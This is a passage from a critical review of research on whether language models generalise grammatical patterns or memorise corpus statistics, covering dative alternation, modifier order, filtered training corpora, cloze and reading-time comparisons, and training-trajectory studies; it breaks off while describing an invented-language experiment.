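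A model could learn these preferences from sentences with *give* and similar verbs. It could also learn them from English as a whole, in which short phrases tend to come first in many constructions. In *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much each source contributes.

They trained models with 125 million parameters on 88 million words of BabyLM, three times for each version of the text. For each test pair, they calculated:

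preference = log P(gave the dog a bone) / length − log P(gave a bone to the dog) / length

A positive value means that the model favours putting the recipient first. Dividing by length compensates for the extra word *to*.

With the dative sentences left as they were, the models' preferences resembled people's. The researchers averaged human ratings for each of 155 verbs and compared them with the averages for their best model, and the correlation was 0.50. The smallest GPT-2 reached 0.59 after training on far more text. These averages mostly reflect which order each verb favours, because they pool sentences of different lengths. The researchers therefore used a different test for the edited corpora, with 2,000 pairs based on real sentences that the models had not seen. They measured how strongly the preference depended on:

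length difference = log(length of recipient) − log(length of thing given)

In "gave him a very old bone", the recipient has one word and the thing given has four, so the length difference is log(1/4), or about −1.4. A model that favours putting short phrases first should prefer this order, so its preference for the order and the length difference are negatively related.

### Balanced, swapped and removed

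The training text contained 66,822 dative sentences. For the balanced version, the researchers took about half of these and added the reverse of each, so the datives no longer favoured putting the shorter phrase first. For the swapped version, they reversed every dative, so the datives favoured the opposite order. They also trained some models without any datives, and others without any sentence that has two phrases after the verb, such as "Jack sprayed the paint on the wall".

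The correlations in the table come from the best of the three models. The regression effects cover all three and take animacy into account. Negative numbers mean that short phrases tend to come first.

| Datives in the training text | Correlation with length difference | Effect of length in the regression |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | −0.43 | −0.174 |
| Balanced | −0.33 | −0.081 |
| Swapped | 0.03 | −0.012 (not significant) |
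| Removed | −0.24 | −0.048 |
| Removed, with similar constructions | −0.22 | −0.056 |

The preference for short phrases remained even when the training text contained no direct evidence of it, but the effect was only about 30% of its original size, as estimated by the regression.

In the swapped version, reversing all the datives only brought the models' preference close to zero. If the models had relied only on datives, the preference should have reversed. The rest of the language seems to have roughly offset the effect of the reversed datives.

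A rough calculation supports this. Suppose the length effect is the sum of a direct part D and an indirect part I, and that swapping the datives changes the sign of D:

I + D = −0.174

I − D = −0.012

This gives I ≈ −0.093 and D ≈ −0.081. In the balanced version D should be zero, so the predicted effect is −0.093, close to the measured −0.081. The sum is less accurate when the datives are missing altogether, because the effect is then only about −0.05. Perhaps a model must be trained on some examples of a construction before it can fully apply a general preference to it.

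The results for animacy are less clear. The regression found no overall effect in any version, including the natural one. Instead, the models' preferences depended on the verb. For example, they preferred "leave it to me" to "leave me it", but "write me a letter" to "write a letter to me". Models trained without datives showed similar differences between verbs, so the differences must have come from other uses of those verbs.

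The researchers also checked their filter by reading 4,000 sentences that it had classified as having no dative, and found one that did. At that rate, the filter would miss 2,250 datives in about 9 million sentences, so they added 2,250 reversed ones to the balanced and removed versions. This figure is a best guess, though they call it a conservative upper bound. With one miss in 4,000, the true number could be as high as about 12,500, which would leave more than 10,000 natural datives with no reversed ones to offset them. The regression effect without datives might be smaller with a perfect filter, though a stricter definition of datives gave similar results.

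### Reordering the whole language

Deleting the datives shows that the models learned part of their preference from other text, but not which feature of that text was responsible. Yao and colleagues suspected that the source was English's general tendency to put short phrases first. To test this, they took the text without datives and similar constructions and reordered every sentence. They used software to split each sentence into a hierarchy of phrases, then sorted the phrases attached to each word by length.

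One version put short phrases first, which left "He uses a fork to eat the green melon from the shop" unchanged. Another put long phrases first, which turned the sentence into "From the shop the melon green eat to uses a fork he". A third put the phrases in random order. The last put long phrases first and also moved the main word of each phrase to the end, as in many languages that tend to put long phrases first.

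| Order of phrases in the training text | Effect of length on datives |
|---|---|
| Short first | −0.064 |
| Random | −0.017 (not significant) |
| Long first | 0.010 (not significant) |
| Long first, main word last | 0.055 |

These models were trained on text with no datives, yet their dative preferences followed the word order in the rest of that text. This is the study's best evidence that models can transfer a general tendency to a construction missing from their training text.

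The long-first models showed less preference for short phrases than the random-order models did, even though they predicted their own kind of text better. This is evidence against the possibility that some models had weak preferences because the rearranged text was so unnatural that they learned everything badly. A greater limitation is that putting long phrases first did not significantly reverse the preference unless the main words moved too, and that edit changes much more than the order of long and short phrases.

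### "These two dogs" and a human preference

A preference that most languages share is a harder case, because some linguists think people are born with it. In most languages, adjectives stand closest to the noun, then numbers, then words like *these*, whichever side of the noun they are on. English has "these two fluffy dogs", and a language that puts all three words after the noun would usually have the mirror image, "dogs fluffy two these". A survey cited by Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld found orders consistent with this pattern in 472 of 576 languages.

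Experiments with invented languages suggest that learners expect this arrangement. George Mason University describes a 2014 experiment in which English speakers learned phrases such as "hat blue" and "shoes two" but never saw an adjective and a number together. Asked to guess how to say "two blue shoes", they tended to choose "shoes blue two" over "shoes two blue", which keeps the English order of the number and adjective. Culbertson and Adger (2017), the linguists who ran the experiment, report in *Data from "Language learners privilege structured meaning over surface frequency"* that learners overwhelmingly favoured the order that preserved the structure.

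English speakers may still have carried the structure over from English. *A Universal Cognitive Bias in Word Order* notes that most such experiments had used English speakers, many of whom already knew the common pattern. The study therefore tested people who spoke only Kîîtharaka, a language of Kenya with an unusual order. In *Evidence of Universal Language Structure From Speakers Whose Language Violates It, 2017-2022*, Culbertson, Martin and colleagues report that these speakers made the same choices as English speakers. This makes transfer from the native language less likely, but it can't show whether the preference is innate or comes from a more general way of learning.

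Language models are useful here because they have no built-in grammar. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld searched 100 million tokens of Wikipedia for noun phrases with more than one of the three kinds of modifier, and found them in 148,367 of about 6 million sentences. They rewrote each of these sentences so that no noun kept more than one modifier. For example, "these two dogs" would become "these dogs" in one sentence and "two dogs" in another.

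They then trained models with 52, 110 and 350 million parameters, five of each size, and tested them on 150 pairs of phrases in normal and swapped order. The models chose the normal order in 76%, 73% and 70% of the pairs. In the smallest models, the normal order was on average about three times as probable as the swapped one. The larger models were also slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, so this isn't a fair test of whether size helps.

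The scores behind these averages differed widely between combinations. The two smaller sizes scored 94% on *these* with a number, as in "these two dogs", and the largest scored 80%. On the other two combinations together, the models averaged only about 63% to 67%. The models' preferences went in the same direction as people's but varied differently across the combinations, since people usually show the strongest preference for *these* with an adjective, which was the models' weakest combination.

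### What was left in the corpus

Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld looked for a simple statistic that would explain the result. Frequency doesn't seem to explain it, because the models' strongest preference was for a combination that included a word like *these*. The corpus contained only about 124,000 phrases with such a word, compared with 1.3 million with a number and 4.2 million with an adjective.

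Word position explains a little more. In the corpus, numbers followed a noun 65,773 times, as in "step 5", and adjectives did so 29,725 times, but *these* and *those* never did. A model could learn from this that *these* never comes directly after the noun, and so belongs at the outer edge of the phrase. But the same counts predict an equally strong preference for *these* before an adjective, which the models didn't have.

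The strength of each modifier's association with its noun doesn't explain the preference either. Predictions based on this association agreed with the models' choices for individual pairs only 52% to 54% of the time.

The researchers searched nearly 6 million sentences for phrases like "Those two were very fast", which could have shown the order of *those* and *two* without a noun, and found none. This is surprising because such phrases are ordinary. Their parser had trouble with "that one", so it may have mislabelled some of these phrases too.

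The researchers deliberately left a more important source of indirect evidence in the corpus. They did not count *the*, *a* or *my* as modifiers, so the training text still included phrases like "the two dogs" and "the fluffy dogs". Since *these* often appears in the same places as *the*, a model could prefer "these two dogs" to "two these dogs" by analogy. That would still be generalisation, but of a modest kind. The analogy also can't explain the whole result, because it doesn't favour "two fluffy dogs" over "fluffy two dogs". Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld acknowledge that their corpus may contain indirect evidence about how modifiers relate.

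Another weakness of the comparison with people is that the models were tested on English phrases, in which structure and surface order agree. The invented language in the 2014 experiment separated the two, since "shoes blue two" preserves only the structure of English and "shoes two blue" only its surface order. The models' success shows that they can recover the English order without examples of it, but not that they would favour "shoes blue two" in a new language.

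### Larger corpora and leaking filters

All of these models are very small by current standards, and most had training texts of about 100 million words. Repeating the experiments on a large commercial model would be very expensive, because Dai and colleagues used about 5,700 hours of GPU time on models with just 67 million parameters.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these studies, *Under the Influence*. They filtered up to 5.6 billion tokens and trained models with designs like those of the two smallest GPT-2 versions. They tested four grammatical patterns. With 1.3 billion tokens or more, removing the direct evidence lowered accuracy to chance or below for three of them. They ask whether models in earlier studies scored somewhat above chance because they had generalised or only because some word combinations were left in the filtered text.

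The clearest drop involved words like *anymore*, which usually need a negative word such as *not*.

| Training text | Accuracy with full text | Accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 68 million tokens | 34% | 18% |
| 130 million tokens | 41% | 26% |
| 1.3 billion tokens | 73% | 46% |
| 5.6 billion tokens | 86% | 54% |

The gap widens as the corpus grows, so more text made direct evidence more important. But the filtered models also improved, from 18% to 54%. The very low scores at the start may be due to sentence length. The researchers added up log-probabilities without correcting for length, which puts longer sentences at a disadvantage, and in their example the correct sentence, "I'm not playing anymore", has one word more than the incorrect "I'm playing anymore". If most of the 100 pairs are like this, 50% is the wrong baseline, and 54% could reflect some learning from indirect evidence.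 The researchers report that other scoring methods did not change their conclusions.

The rest of the evidence against generalisation is weaker. On one pattern, which included pairs like "Which girls ran?" and "Which ran girls?", the largest model scored only 58.7% even when trained on the full text, so its score had little room to fall. The original GPT-2 models scored only 67% to 69% on the pattern with *himself* and *herself*.

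The filters also removed different things. Sindlinger and colleagues tried to delete every sentence with the pattern they were testing. Patil and colleagues removed *ever* from one setting at a time, so a model tested on *ever* after *only* could still learn about the word from sentences with *not*. Both results can be right, because models may extend a pattern from one setting to another but fail when the training text has no examples of it in any setting.

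If a filter missed some of the sentences it was meant to remove, models would look better at generalising than they are. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that their filter missed noisy sentences for the one pattern on which performance stayed well above chance, pairs like "There are few cars" and "There are all cars". Patil and colleagues wrote broad filters, preferring to remove too much rather than too little. Dai and colleagues reused those filters but did not check by hand how much they had missed.

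### Whether learning from related sentences amounts to a rule

The effect of removing related sentences depends on what they have in common with the test. Dai and colleagues searched for these sentences using influence functions, which estimate how a model's preferences would change if a training sentence had counted slightly more or less. For each of the 15 patterns, they set aside the direct evidence, deleted the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences and retrained the models. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than when they deleted random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Deleting sentences that only shared words with the test lowered accuracy less.

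One test sentence was "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves", and one of the influential training sentences was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves". They share almost no words except *themselves*, and the training sentence has no clause like "who can sell some couch" between its subject and verb. To benefit from the training sentence, a model has to apply the link between a plural subject and *themselves* across that clause, which requires more than matching strings.

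Other cases are less impressive. For "Raymond is selling this sketch", one of the influential sentences was "It is not positioned to compete with those products". This counts as indirect evidence only because the filter removed just the nouns used in the test. In the ordinary sense, "those products" is a direct example of the pattern. A model that learns the pattern from *products* and applies it to *sketch* is generalising to a new word, which it could do either by a rule or by analogy with similar nouns.

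Several results don't look like what a strict rule would produce. The dative models' preferences differed between verbs. Misra and Mahowald also divided their 2,448 examples into two halves, one with more varied words and one with more repetition. Models trained on the varied half generally gave higher scores to new phrases, although varying only the numbers made little difference. Variety may help a model learn a general pattern, but it also gives the model more stored examples that resemble a new phrase, so this result doesn't show whether the models use a rule or analogy either.

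Knowing a rule includes knowing where it doesn't apply. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) points out that most controlled training experiments have examined what helps models accept unseen forms, not what leads them to reject forms that seem to fit a pattern. The low scores for "a blue five pencils" are a small piece of evidence about models' ability to reject such forms.

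*Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* reports the most direct failure. It added made-up words to the training text instead of removing real sentences. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, models learned from sentences in which a made-up noun X appeared just as in the test, such as "X loves herself", but not from slightly different ones such as "X helping the child loves herself". A person would conclude from either sentence that X is female. But a few sentences about one new word are far less evidence than the tens of thousands of phrases like "a few days" that helped with "a beautiful five days". A model might therefore generalise well about a construction and still be poor at applying what it has learned to a new word.

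## Next-word guesses and factual answers compared with corpus counts

Retraining a model on edited text is too expensive to repeat for every phrase and fact a large model handles, so researchers mostly go back to comparing a model's output with corpus counts when they study next-word prediction and question answering. The results depend heavily on the task and on what the researchers count.

### Guessing the next word

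In a cloze test, people read the beginning of a sentence and supply the next word. If 40 out of 100 people complete "He hated bees and feared encountering a" with *hive*, the cloze probability of *hive* is 0.4. This is the closest human task to what a language model does in pre-training.

*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compares people's guesses at the next word with the predictions of Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. It uses a public collection of 3,085 sentence beginnings, each with at least 100 answers. Psychologists wrote the sentences for experiments, so Pythia's training corpus, the Pile, probably doesn't contain them. The corpus measure is a table of 5-gram counts from Wikipedia.

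Larger models followed the counts less closely. The rank correlation was 0.57 for the model with 70 million parameters and 0.44 for the one with 2.8 billion. Larger models generally matched people better, as they did for colours when the prompt contained examples. The correlation between people's answers and the 5-gram counts was only 0.177.

Overall, Pythia had a correlation of 0.375 with people and 0.483 with the 5-gram counts. Holding the counts constant lowers the correlation with people only slightly, to about 0.34, so very little of that match comes from 5-grams. Holding people's answers constant leaves a correlation of about 0.46 with the counts, so Pythia follows short word sequences in ways that people don't.

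For example, in the sentence about bees, the 160-million-parameter model's five most probable continuations included *new*, which is common after *a* but wasn't among people's five most frequent answers. The largest model's top five included *colony* and the token *was*, probably the start of *wasp*.

Pythia also comes in versions trained on a copy of the Pile without duplicate text. These versions followed the 5-gram counts less closely, especially at the smaller sizes, and usually matched people's guesses better. This is more direct evidence than the size trend because it compares models of the same size trained on different text. Repetition in the corpus evidently makes models more likely to reproduce stored word sequences and less likely to predict the words people would choose.

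The lower correlation in larger models is weaker evidence of abstraction than it seems. A 5-gram table predicts the next word only from the four words "and feared encountering a", so it can't use the word *bees*. A model that links *bees* with *swarm* will make different predictions from the table even if it has only stored how often the two words occur near each other. Jacobs and Grobol attribute the larger models' success to a greater capacity for memorisation, but describe small models as more prone to memorising n-grams. Both can be true if larger models store longer-range associations as well as short sequences.

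The researchers also conclude that larger models are closer to people in meaning, but the evidence is thin. In one test, they compared each word's 20 nearest neighbours in meaning among the model's answers with those among people's answers. The overlap was 48.7% for the 70-million-parameter model and 49.8% for the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

Cloze answers are also a coarse standard, because a word that people would choose one time in a thousand will usually not appear in 100 answers. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, found that on four of six measures, GPT-2's probabilities predicted how long people spent reading words better than cloze answers did. GPT-2 lost this advantage when they replaced its exact probabilities with a sample of words as small as the human one. Sampling error therefore limits how well any model can match the cloze rankings, particularly among rare answers, so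 a correlation of 0.375 may be closer to the highest achievable value than it looks.

### Larger models and reading times

Reading times are another measure of what people expect, because an unexpected word usually takes longer to read. Researchers calculate a word's surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives it:

surprisal = −log P(word | preceding words)

They first predict reading times from simpler properties, such as the word's length, and then measure how much adding surprisal improves the prediction.

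Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested 17 models from three families, the largest of which had 66 billion parameters. Perhaps surprisingly, the smallest model in each family fitted people's reading times best, and the fit got worse with every increase in size.

Much of the larger models' error in predicting reading times came from names, other nouns and adjectives. A large model gives *Presley* a very high probability after *Elvis*, for example, but names tend to slow readers down, so the larger models underestimated how long people would spend on such words. Oh and Schuler suggest that these models memorise sequences from far more text than any person could read, which makes their predictions less like a person's.

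The models might have seen the test passages in training, since many of the passages are online. Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, trained three new models on about 21 billion tokens of the Pile that shared no run of more than 11 tokens with any test passage. The larger models still did worse. They then trained the models on the test passages, which made this effect of size stronger. Seeing the passages in training can therefore exaggerate the effect but doesn't explain it.

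Oh and colleagues now attribute the effect to complex associations between words rather than to memory of exact sequences. Their experiment rules out memory of the test passages but not of shorter strings, since the models could still have learned *Elvis Presley* as a unit from thousands of other texts.

Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose that the explanation is how people read. People typically spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, which is probably too little time to combine it fully with everything before it. Their eye movements may therefore depend mostly on simple associations with the previous word or two.

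For Pythia, the researchers calculated n-gram surprisal from the model's actual training corpus, the Pile, rather than a proxy. Across many checkpoints of models of different sizes, the more closely a model's surprisal followed two-word counts, the more closely it generally followed reading times. On one set of passages, these two correlations correlated with each other at 0.993. This figure overstates the independent evidence because neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, but two other model families showed a similar pattern.

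If this account is right, a model can match people's reading times better because it behaves more like a table of counts. Reading times would then be a poor way to test models for abstraction. People completing a cloze sentence have time to think about its meaning, which may be why larger models match their answers better.

The newest results complicate this account. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained five Chinese models on the same 30 billion tokens and tested them on three collections of reading times. The table shows, in log-likelihood, how much each model's surprisal improved predictions of total reading time. The figures are comparable only within a row.

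| Text people read | 14M | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

Larger models did better on the novel, while the two largest did worse than the 160-million-parameter model on the other texts. The n-gram account doesn't fully explain this difference. The correlation between the largest model's surprisal and three-word counts fell by 0.19 from its peak on both the novel and the news reports. But the model's fit to total reading time fell only 3% from its best on the novel, compared with 24% on the news.

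The genre may matter, but the study included only one novel, so it can't separate the effect of genre from the effects of that collection's other features. Zhu and colleagues also took their n-gram counts from Wikipedia, which may be a poor guide to the language of detective fiction.

Memorised detail doesn't explain every poor fit to human reading times. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) found that models with a fading memory for earlier words became better at predicting text but worse at predicting reading times. If memorisation were the cause, the models would have underestimated reading times for rare words, but they didn't.

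### Counting questions and answers together

Short word sequences are even less useful for studying factual answers. What matters there is the link between a phrase in the question and a phrase in the answer, and in the corpus these may be several sentences apart. Wang and colleagues therefore measure distributional memorisation with counts designed for each task:

1. They take the inputs and correct outputs of a test, such as questions and answers, and list pairs of n-grams with one from each side.
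2. They keep the pairs that are similar in meaning, according to a separate model that represents text as vectors.
3. They count how many documents in the Pile contain both n-grams, and divide by how often the input n-gram occurs.
4. They give Pythia the question and record the probability of the n-gram in the correct answer.
5. They calculate the rank correlation between the corpus estimates and Pythia's probabilities.

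The corpus estimate is:

P(answer phrase | question phrase) = documents with both phrases / occurrences of the question phrase

Suppose that "on the moon" occurs 10,000 times and that 2,000 documents contain both this phrase and "Neil Armstrong". The estimate would be 0.2.

This method can detect links that a 5-gram table misses, but two phrases can appear in the same document without being connected. A page that mentions Neil Armstrong and the moon might be about Armstrong's childhood. The correlation also uses the probability of the correct answer, which may be high even when the model assigns a higher probability to a wrong one.

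### Translation, facts and reasoning

Wang and colleagues tested Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters on tasks including translation, trivia questions, exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) and mathematical word problems (GSM8K).

| Task | Correlation with counts of three-word pairs | Change in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | above 0.35 | stronger |
| MMLU, knowledge subjects | above 0.25 | weaker |
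| MMLU, reasoning subjects | lower than for knowledge subjects | weaker |

For translation, none of the correlations was statistically significant, although Pythia translated better when the Pile contained more of the relevant phrase pairs. Larger models also produced more phrase pairs that never occurred together in any Pile document. The researchers suggest that the models transfer translation skills between languages.

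This is plausible, and a model can't have memorised verbatim a phrase pair that the corpus doesn't contain. But it could have learned the Spanish words for *results* and *vote* in different places and combined them. New phrases can also be wrong. For example, the 410-million-parameter model turned a plan to stabilise the financial sector into a proposal from a regional development commission for social security. But larger models translated better overall, so their additional new phrases can't all be mistakes.

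The trivia questions gave the clearest evidence of dependence on the corpus. Accuracy and the correlation with pair counts both increased with model size. However, the correlation with the ∞-gram model, which counts only unbroken runs of words, was below 0.25 and fell as the models grew. Whether larger models seem to memorise more or less therefore depends on the counts used.

In the knowledge subjects of MMLU, such as world religions, the correlation fell as models got larger. Wang and colleagues suggest that these questions involve rarer knowledge, so larger models have to depart from the corpus frequencies to answer them. The correlation was weaker for reasoning subjects, such as physics, than for knowledge subjects when measured with three-word pairs, but similar for both with five-word pairs.

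The word problems showed no significant correlation for either Pythia or OLMo. The models' rankings also disagreed more with the counts' rankings as the models grew. Wang and colleagues conclude that generalisation drives the improvement in reasoning.

That conclusion is much stronger than the evidence supports. In the paper's tests, Pythia-12B solved less than 3% of the word problems, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo solved about 3% at most. These models could hardly solve such problems, whether from memory or by generalising, so the low correlation may only reflect guessing. The translation result is better evidence because the larger models clearly improved on that task.

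The researchers also estimated how much particular documents had influenced the answers, by checking whether training on a document would change the model's weights in a way that made the correct answer more probable. Documents that contained both phrases of a pair helped more than those with only the answer phrase. The estimated influence was greatest for trivia and smallest for translation, which fits the correlations. The estimate is rough because it covered only 50 documents of each kind per test example.

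A practical test is less convincing. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the task instructions to contain phrases that were either common or rare in the corpus. Pythia-12B answered 28.7% of the trivia questions correctly with common phrases and 23.2% with rare ones. On the word problems, where they expected rare phrases to help, the scores were nearly the same, at 2.7% and 2.8%. The instructions also differed in content, so phrase frequency may not explain even the trivia result.

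### How well known a name is

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked two OLMo models how popular various people, places, organisations, works of art and products were, a question much closer to frequency itself. They also counted how often the names and their alternatives occurred in the models' training text of 7.4 trillion tokens, and called this count exposure.

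The researchers randomly chose 5,000 names of each type and kept the 200 with the lowest counts and the 200 with the highest, for a total of 2,000 names. They asked the models to score each name from 0 to 1,000, and separately asked which of two names was more popular. They converted these pairwise answers into a ranking.

The human standard was the number of views each Wikipedia page received from July 2015 to December 2024, and no annotators rated the names. Page views show what people look up, which may differ from what they would call popular. The table gives the average correlation of each measure with exposure.

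| Measure | All names | Rarest 200 of each type | Most common 200 of each type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| OLMo 7B, scores | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 |
| OLMo 7B, pairs | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
| OLMo 32B, scores | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| OLMo 32B, pairs | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

The correlations for all names look high partly because the researchers left out the middle of the range. A measure that perfectly separated the common names from the rare ones, but ranked them at random within each group, would still have a rank correlation of about 0.75. The much lower correlations within the groups better indicate how precisely the models follow exposure.

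Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements are closer to exposure than to Wikipedia popularity. To show this, they would need the correlation between the models' judgements and page views, but their table reports only correlations with exposure. For the 32-billion-parameter model's judgements of pairs, the two published correlations are 0.795 and 0.755. Given these values, the missing correlation could be anywhere from about 0.20 to almost 1.

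*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that the log-probability of a name correlated with its page views at 0.70 on average across 22 models. Log-probability is a different measure from a judgement of popularity, so this result doesn't show how well models' judgements of popularity match page views.

The larger OLMo model follows exposure more closely than page views do, especially among rare names. One possible reason is that the model's judgements and the counts contain the same errors. If an obscure footballer shares a name with a famous singer, both the count and the model's judgement may be too high, while the footballer's page views are unaffected. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to remove ambiguous alternative names, which should have reduced this problem but may not have eliminated it.

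Even a perfect correlation with exposure wouldn't mean that the models had failed to generalise. People write more about popular things, so how often a name occurs is good evidence of its popularity. A person who had read the same text might well answer the same way.

### Why the task and the choice of counts both matter

Some of the differences between tasks probably reflect how much each task depends on memory. A model can't work out the name of a singer's first album from general principles, so it needs to have seen the fact, and it helps to have seen it many times. It can build a translation from words and patterns it has learned separately. For a mathematical problem with new numbers, it has to calculate the answer or adapt the solution of a similar problem.

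The pair counts also suit trivia better than arithmetic problems. A document that contains phrases from both a trivia question and its answer may well state the fact, but one that contains "how many apples" and "17" is almost no help with a particular sum. A model could memorise 100 solved problems, copy their steps and insert new numbers. Its probabilities might then not correlate with the pair counts, even though it relied heavily on memorised examples.

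A low correlation is therefore better evidence of generalisation if the model answers correctly and its answers don't correlate with other plausible counts either. For the sums, researchers could count worked solutions that use the same sequence of steps, whatever the numbers or objects. If those counts predicted which problems a model could solve, the low correlation with phrase-pair counts would have been due to a poor choice of what to count.

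## Whether general patterns or individual examples are learned first

A finished model's output often fits two explanations equally well, so some researchers look at the order in which behaviours appear during training. If a model builds general patterns out of stored examples, it should first learn how individual words are used, such as what usually follows *give*, and only later treat *give* and *sell* alike. If it learns general patterns first, it should start by treating verbs of giving as a group and later learn how each verb is used.

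Researchers have long argued over whether children learn general patterns or individual examples first. Young children often use a verb only with the nouns and structures they have heard it with, which suggests that they start from examples. But they can work out what a made-up verb means from the structure of a sentence, and they say things like "you can't happy me", which they are unlikely to have heard.

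### Verbs of giving and verbs of motion

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, followed the smallest version of GPT-2 through 450 checkpoints. They tested it on real sentences from Wikipedia with verbs from four classes:

| Class | Verbs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Giving | 35 | Chipotle gave away free burritos to the … |
| Motion | 36 | Toby accordingly goes to the … |
| Reciprocal | 16 | Cherry recalled Orr had refused to speak with the … |
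| Spraying and loading | 16 | Ray and Devon then sprayed the table with the … |

At each checkpoint, they recorded the probability of every possible next token and averaged these over all the sentences with the same verb. They then measured how far apart two verbs were with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of a set of probabilities:

D(P, Q) = H((P + Q) / 2) − (H(P) + H(Q)) / 2

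The distance between two verbs is zero if the model makes identical predictions after both. Growing distances between verbs of the same class indicate word-level learning. To detect class-level learning, the researchers compared verbs of giving with verbs of motion, and reciprocal verbs with verbs of spraying and loading, and counted the verbs that were significantly further from the other class than from their own.

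Jian and Manning conclude that GPT-2 learns abstractions first. The classes of giving and motion verbs separated 50 training steps before verbs within either class began to diverge. For the other pair of classes, both changes began at the same time. The distance between the giving and motion classes peaked at step 3,000, but verbs of the same class kept diverging until training ended at step 400,000.

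A lead of 50 steps is small. The checkpoints are almost 900 steps apart on average, and although they must be closer together early in training, the lead may span only one or two of them. Three training runs gave similar results, so the lead is probably not an accident of one run.

A more serious problem is that the sentences differ in more than the verb. Verbs of giving usually have an object before *to*, as in "gave away free burritos to the", while verbs of motion don't. A model that used only the last few words could therefore separate the two classes without learning anything about the verbs.

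A second experiment found the same order in other structures. "The person that they sold the land to" needs no noun after *to*, but "The person thinks that they sold the land to" does. GPT-2 learned this difference for whole groups of verbs at once, but at different times for different groups. It learned the difference at a median training step of about 950 for reciprocal verbs and 1,900 for verbs of giving. The patterns it learned first were therefore narrower than a rule that applies to every verb.

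### What this says about children

Some linguists have cited language models as support for the view that people learn from stored examples, because the models have enough parameters to memorise much of what they read. If Jian and Manning are right, that argument fails. Some theories hold instead that children are born with certain linguistic categories. GPT-2 has none built in, so the result also suggests that early class-wide behaviour would not by itself show that categories are innate.

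GPT-2 shows only that a learner of this kind is possible. It also had far more text to learn from at this stage than a young child does. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, studied GPT-2 models from the same source and reported that each training step covered about half a million tokens. The model had therefore processed about 150 million tokens by step 300, when giving and motion were clearly separate. That is a sizeable share of the language even a college-age speaker has encountered, so this early point in GPT-2's training does not correspond to an early stage of human language learning.

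### Memorisers that seem to learn classes first

To rule out an effect of the corpus itself, Jian and Manning also ran a program that only counted which words occurred after each verb. In that program, individual verbs diverged before the verb classes separated, whereas in GPT-2 the classes separated first. Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026) replied in *Exemplars in Disguise* that a program of this kind can produce either order.

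They simulated 71 verbs in two classes. Each verb had 50 favoured next words, some common to all verbs, some shared by its class and some largely its own. The learner estimated each verb's probabilities only from that verb's own occurrences:

P(word | verb) = (count of word after verb + k) / (occurrences of verb + k × V)

V is the size of the vocabulary, here 1,000 words. The constant k gives every word some imaginary occurrences at the start, so a learner with a large k changes its estimates slowly. The learner is a pure memoriser because nothing it learns about *give* can affect its estimates for *sell*.

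| k | Classes first | Single verbs first | Tie or no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 41% | 19% |
| 1 | 70% | 17% | 13% |

The order changes because the two kinds of learning are measured by different criteria. Class learning counts as soon as verbs are consistently further from the other class than from their own, however small the distances are. Word learning counts only once the average distance within a class exceeds 0.01. Suppose the distances are 0.004 within a class and 0.006 between classes. The verbs already differ both within and between classes, but only class learning counts.

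This is a strong objection to using the order as proof of abstraction, but Houghton and Kapatsinski acknowledge that it doesn't show GPT-2 is a memoriser. Their simulation also doesn't fully explain the original counting program. That program used a k of 0.5, presumably with GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which is much heavier smoothing than in the simulation. Heavier smoothing should favour classes, yet single verbs came first in the original program.

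GPT-2 also differs from the simulated learners in an important way. In *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling* (2026), Kapatsinski found that GPT-2 combines evidence from different contexts, especially when a context is rare, and that it does this less as training goes on. Such a model would start with broad averages and gradually learn what is particular to each word. Houghton and Kapatsinski don't count this pooling as evidence of abstraction, because what a network has learned about *give* includes what *give* has in common with *sell*, and it may not be possible to separate the two.

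Testing a model on combinations it has never seen can still show whether it memorises or generalises. Before a verb's first occurrence, a pure memoriser has no basis for predicting what follows it, whereas a learner that pools evidence does. Jian and Manning didn't split their verbs by whether the model had seen them yet, but the study of adjective pairs did something similar by splitting the pairs by checkpoint.

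### A language with a known perfect score

In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) used an invented language in which they could calculate exactly how well a learner should do without memorising anything. The language has 60 words, ten in each of the categories A, B, C, D, E and U. Every sentence contains one word from each category, in the order ABCDE, with the U word at the beginning or the end.

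The five-word core can take 100,000 (10⁵) forms. The researchers used 50,000 of these for training and kept 5,000 others for testing. Each training core occurs with all ten U words in both positions, so the training text has a million different sentences. The training text contains every word in the test sentences, but none of their combinations of A to E.

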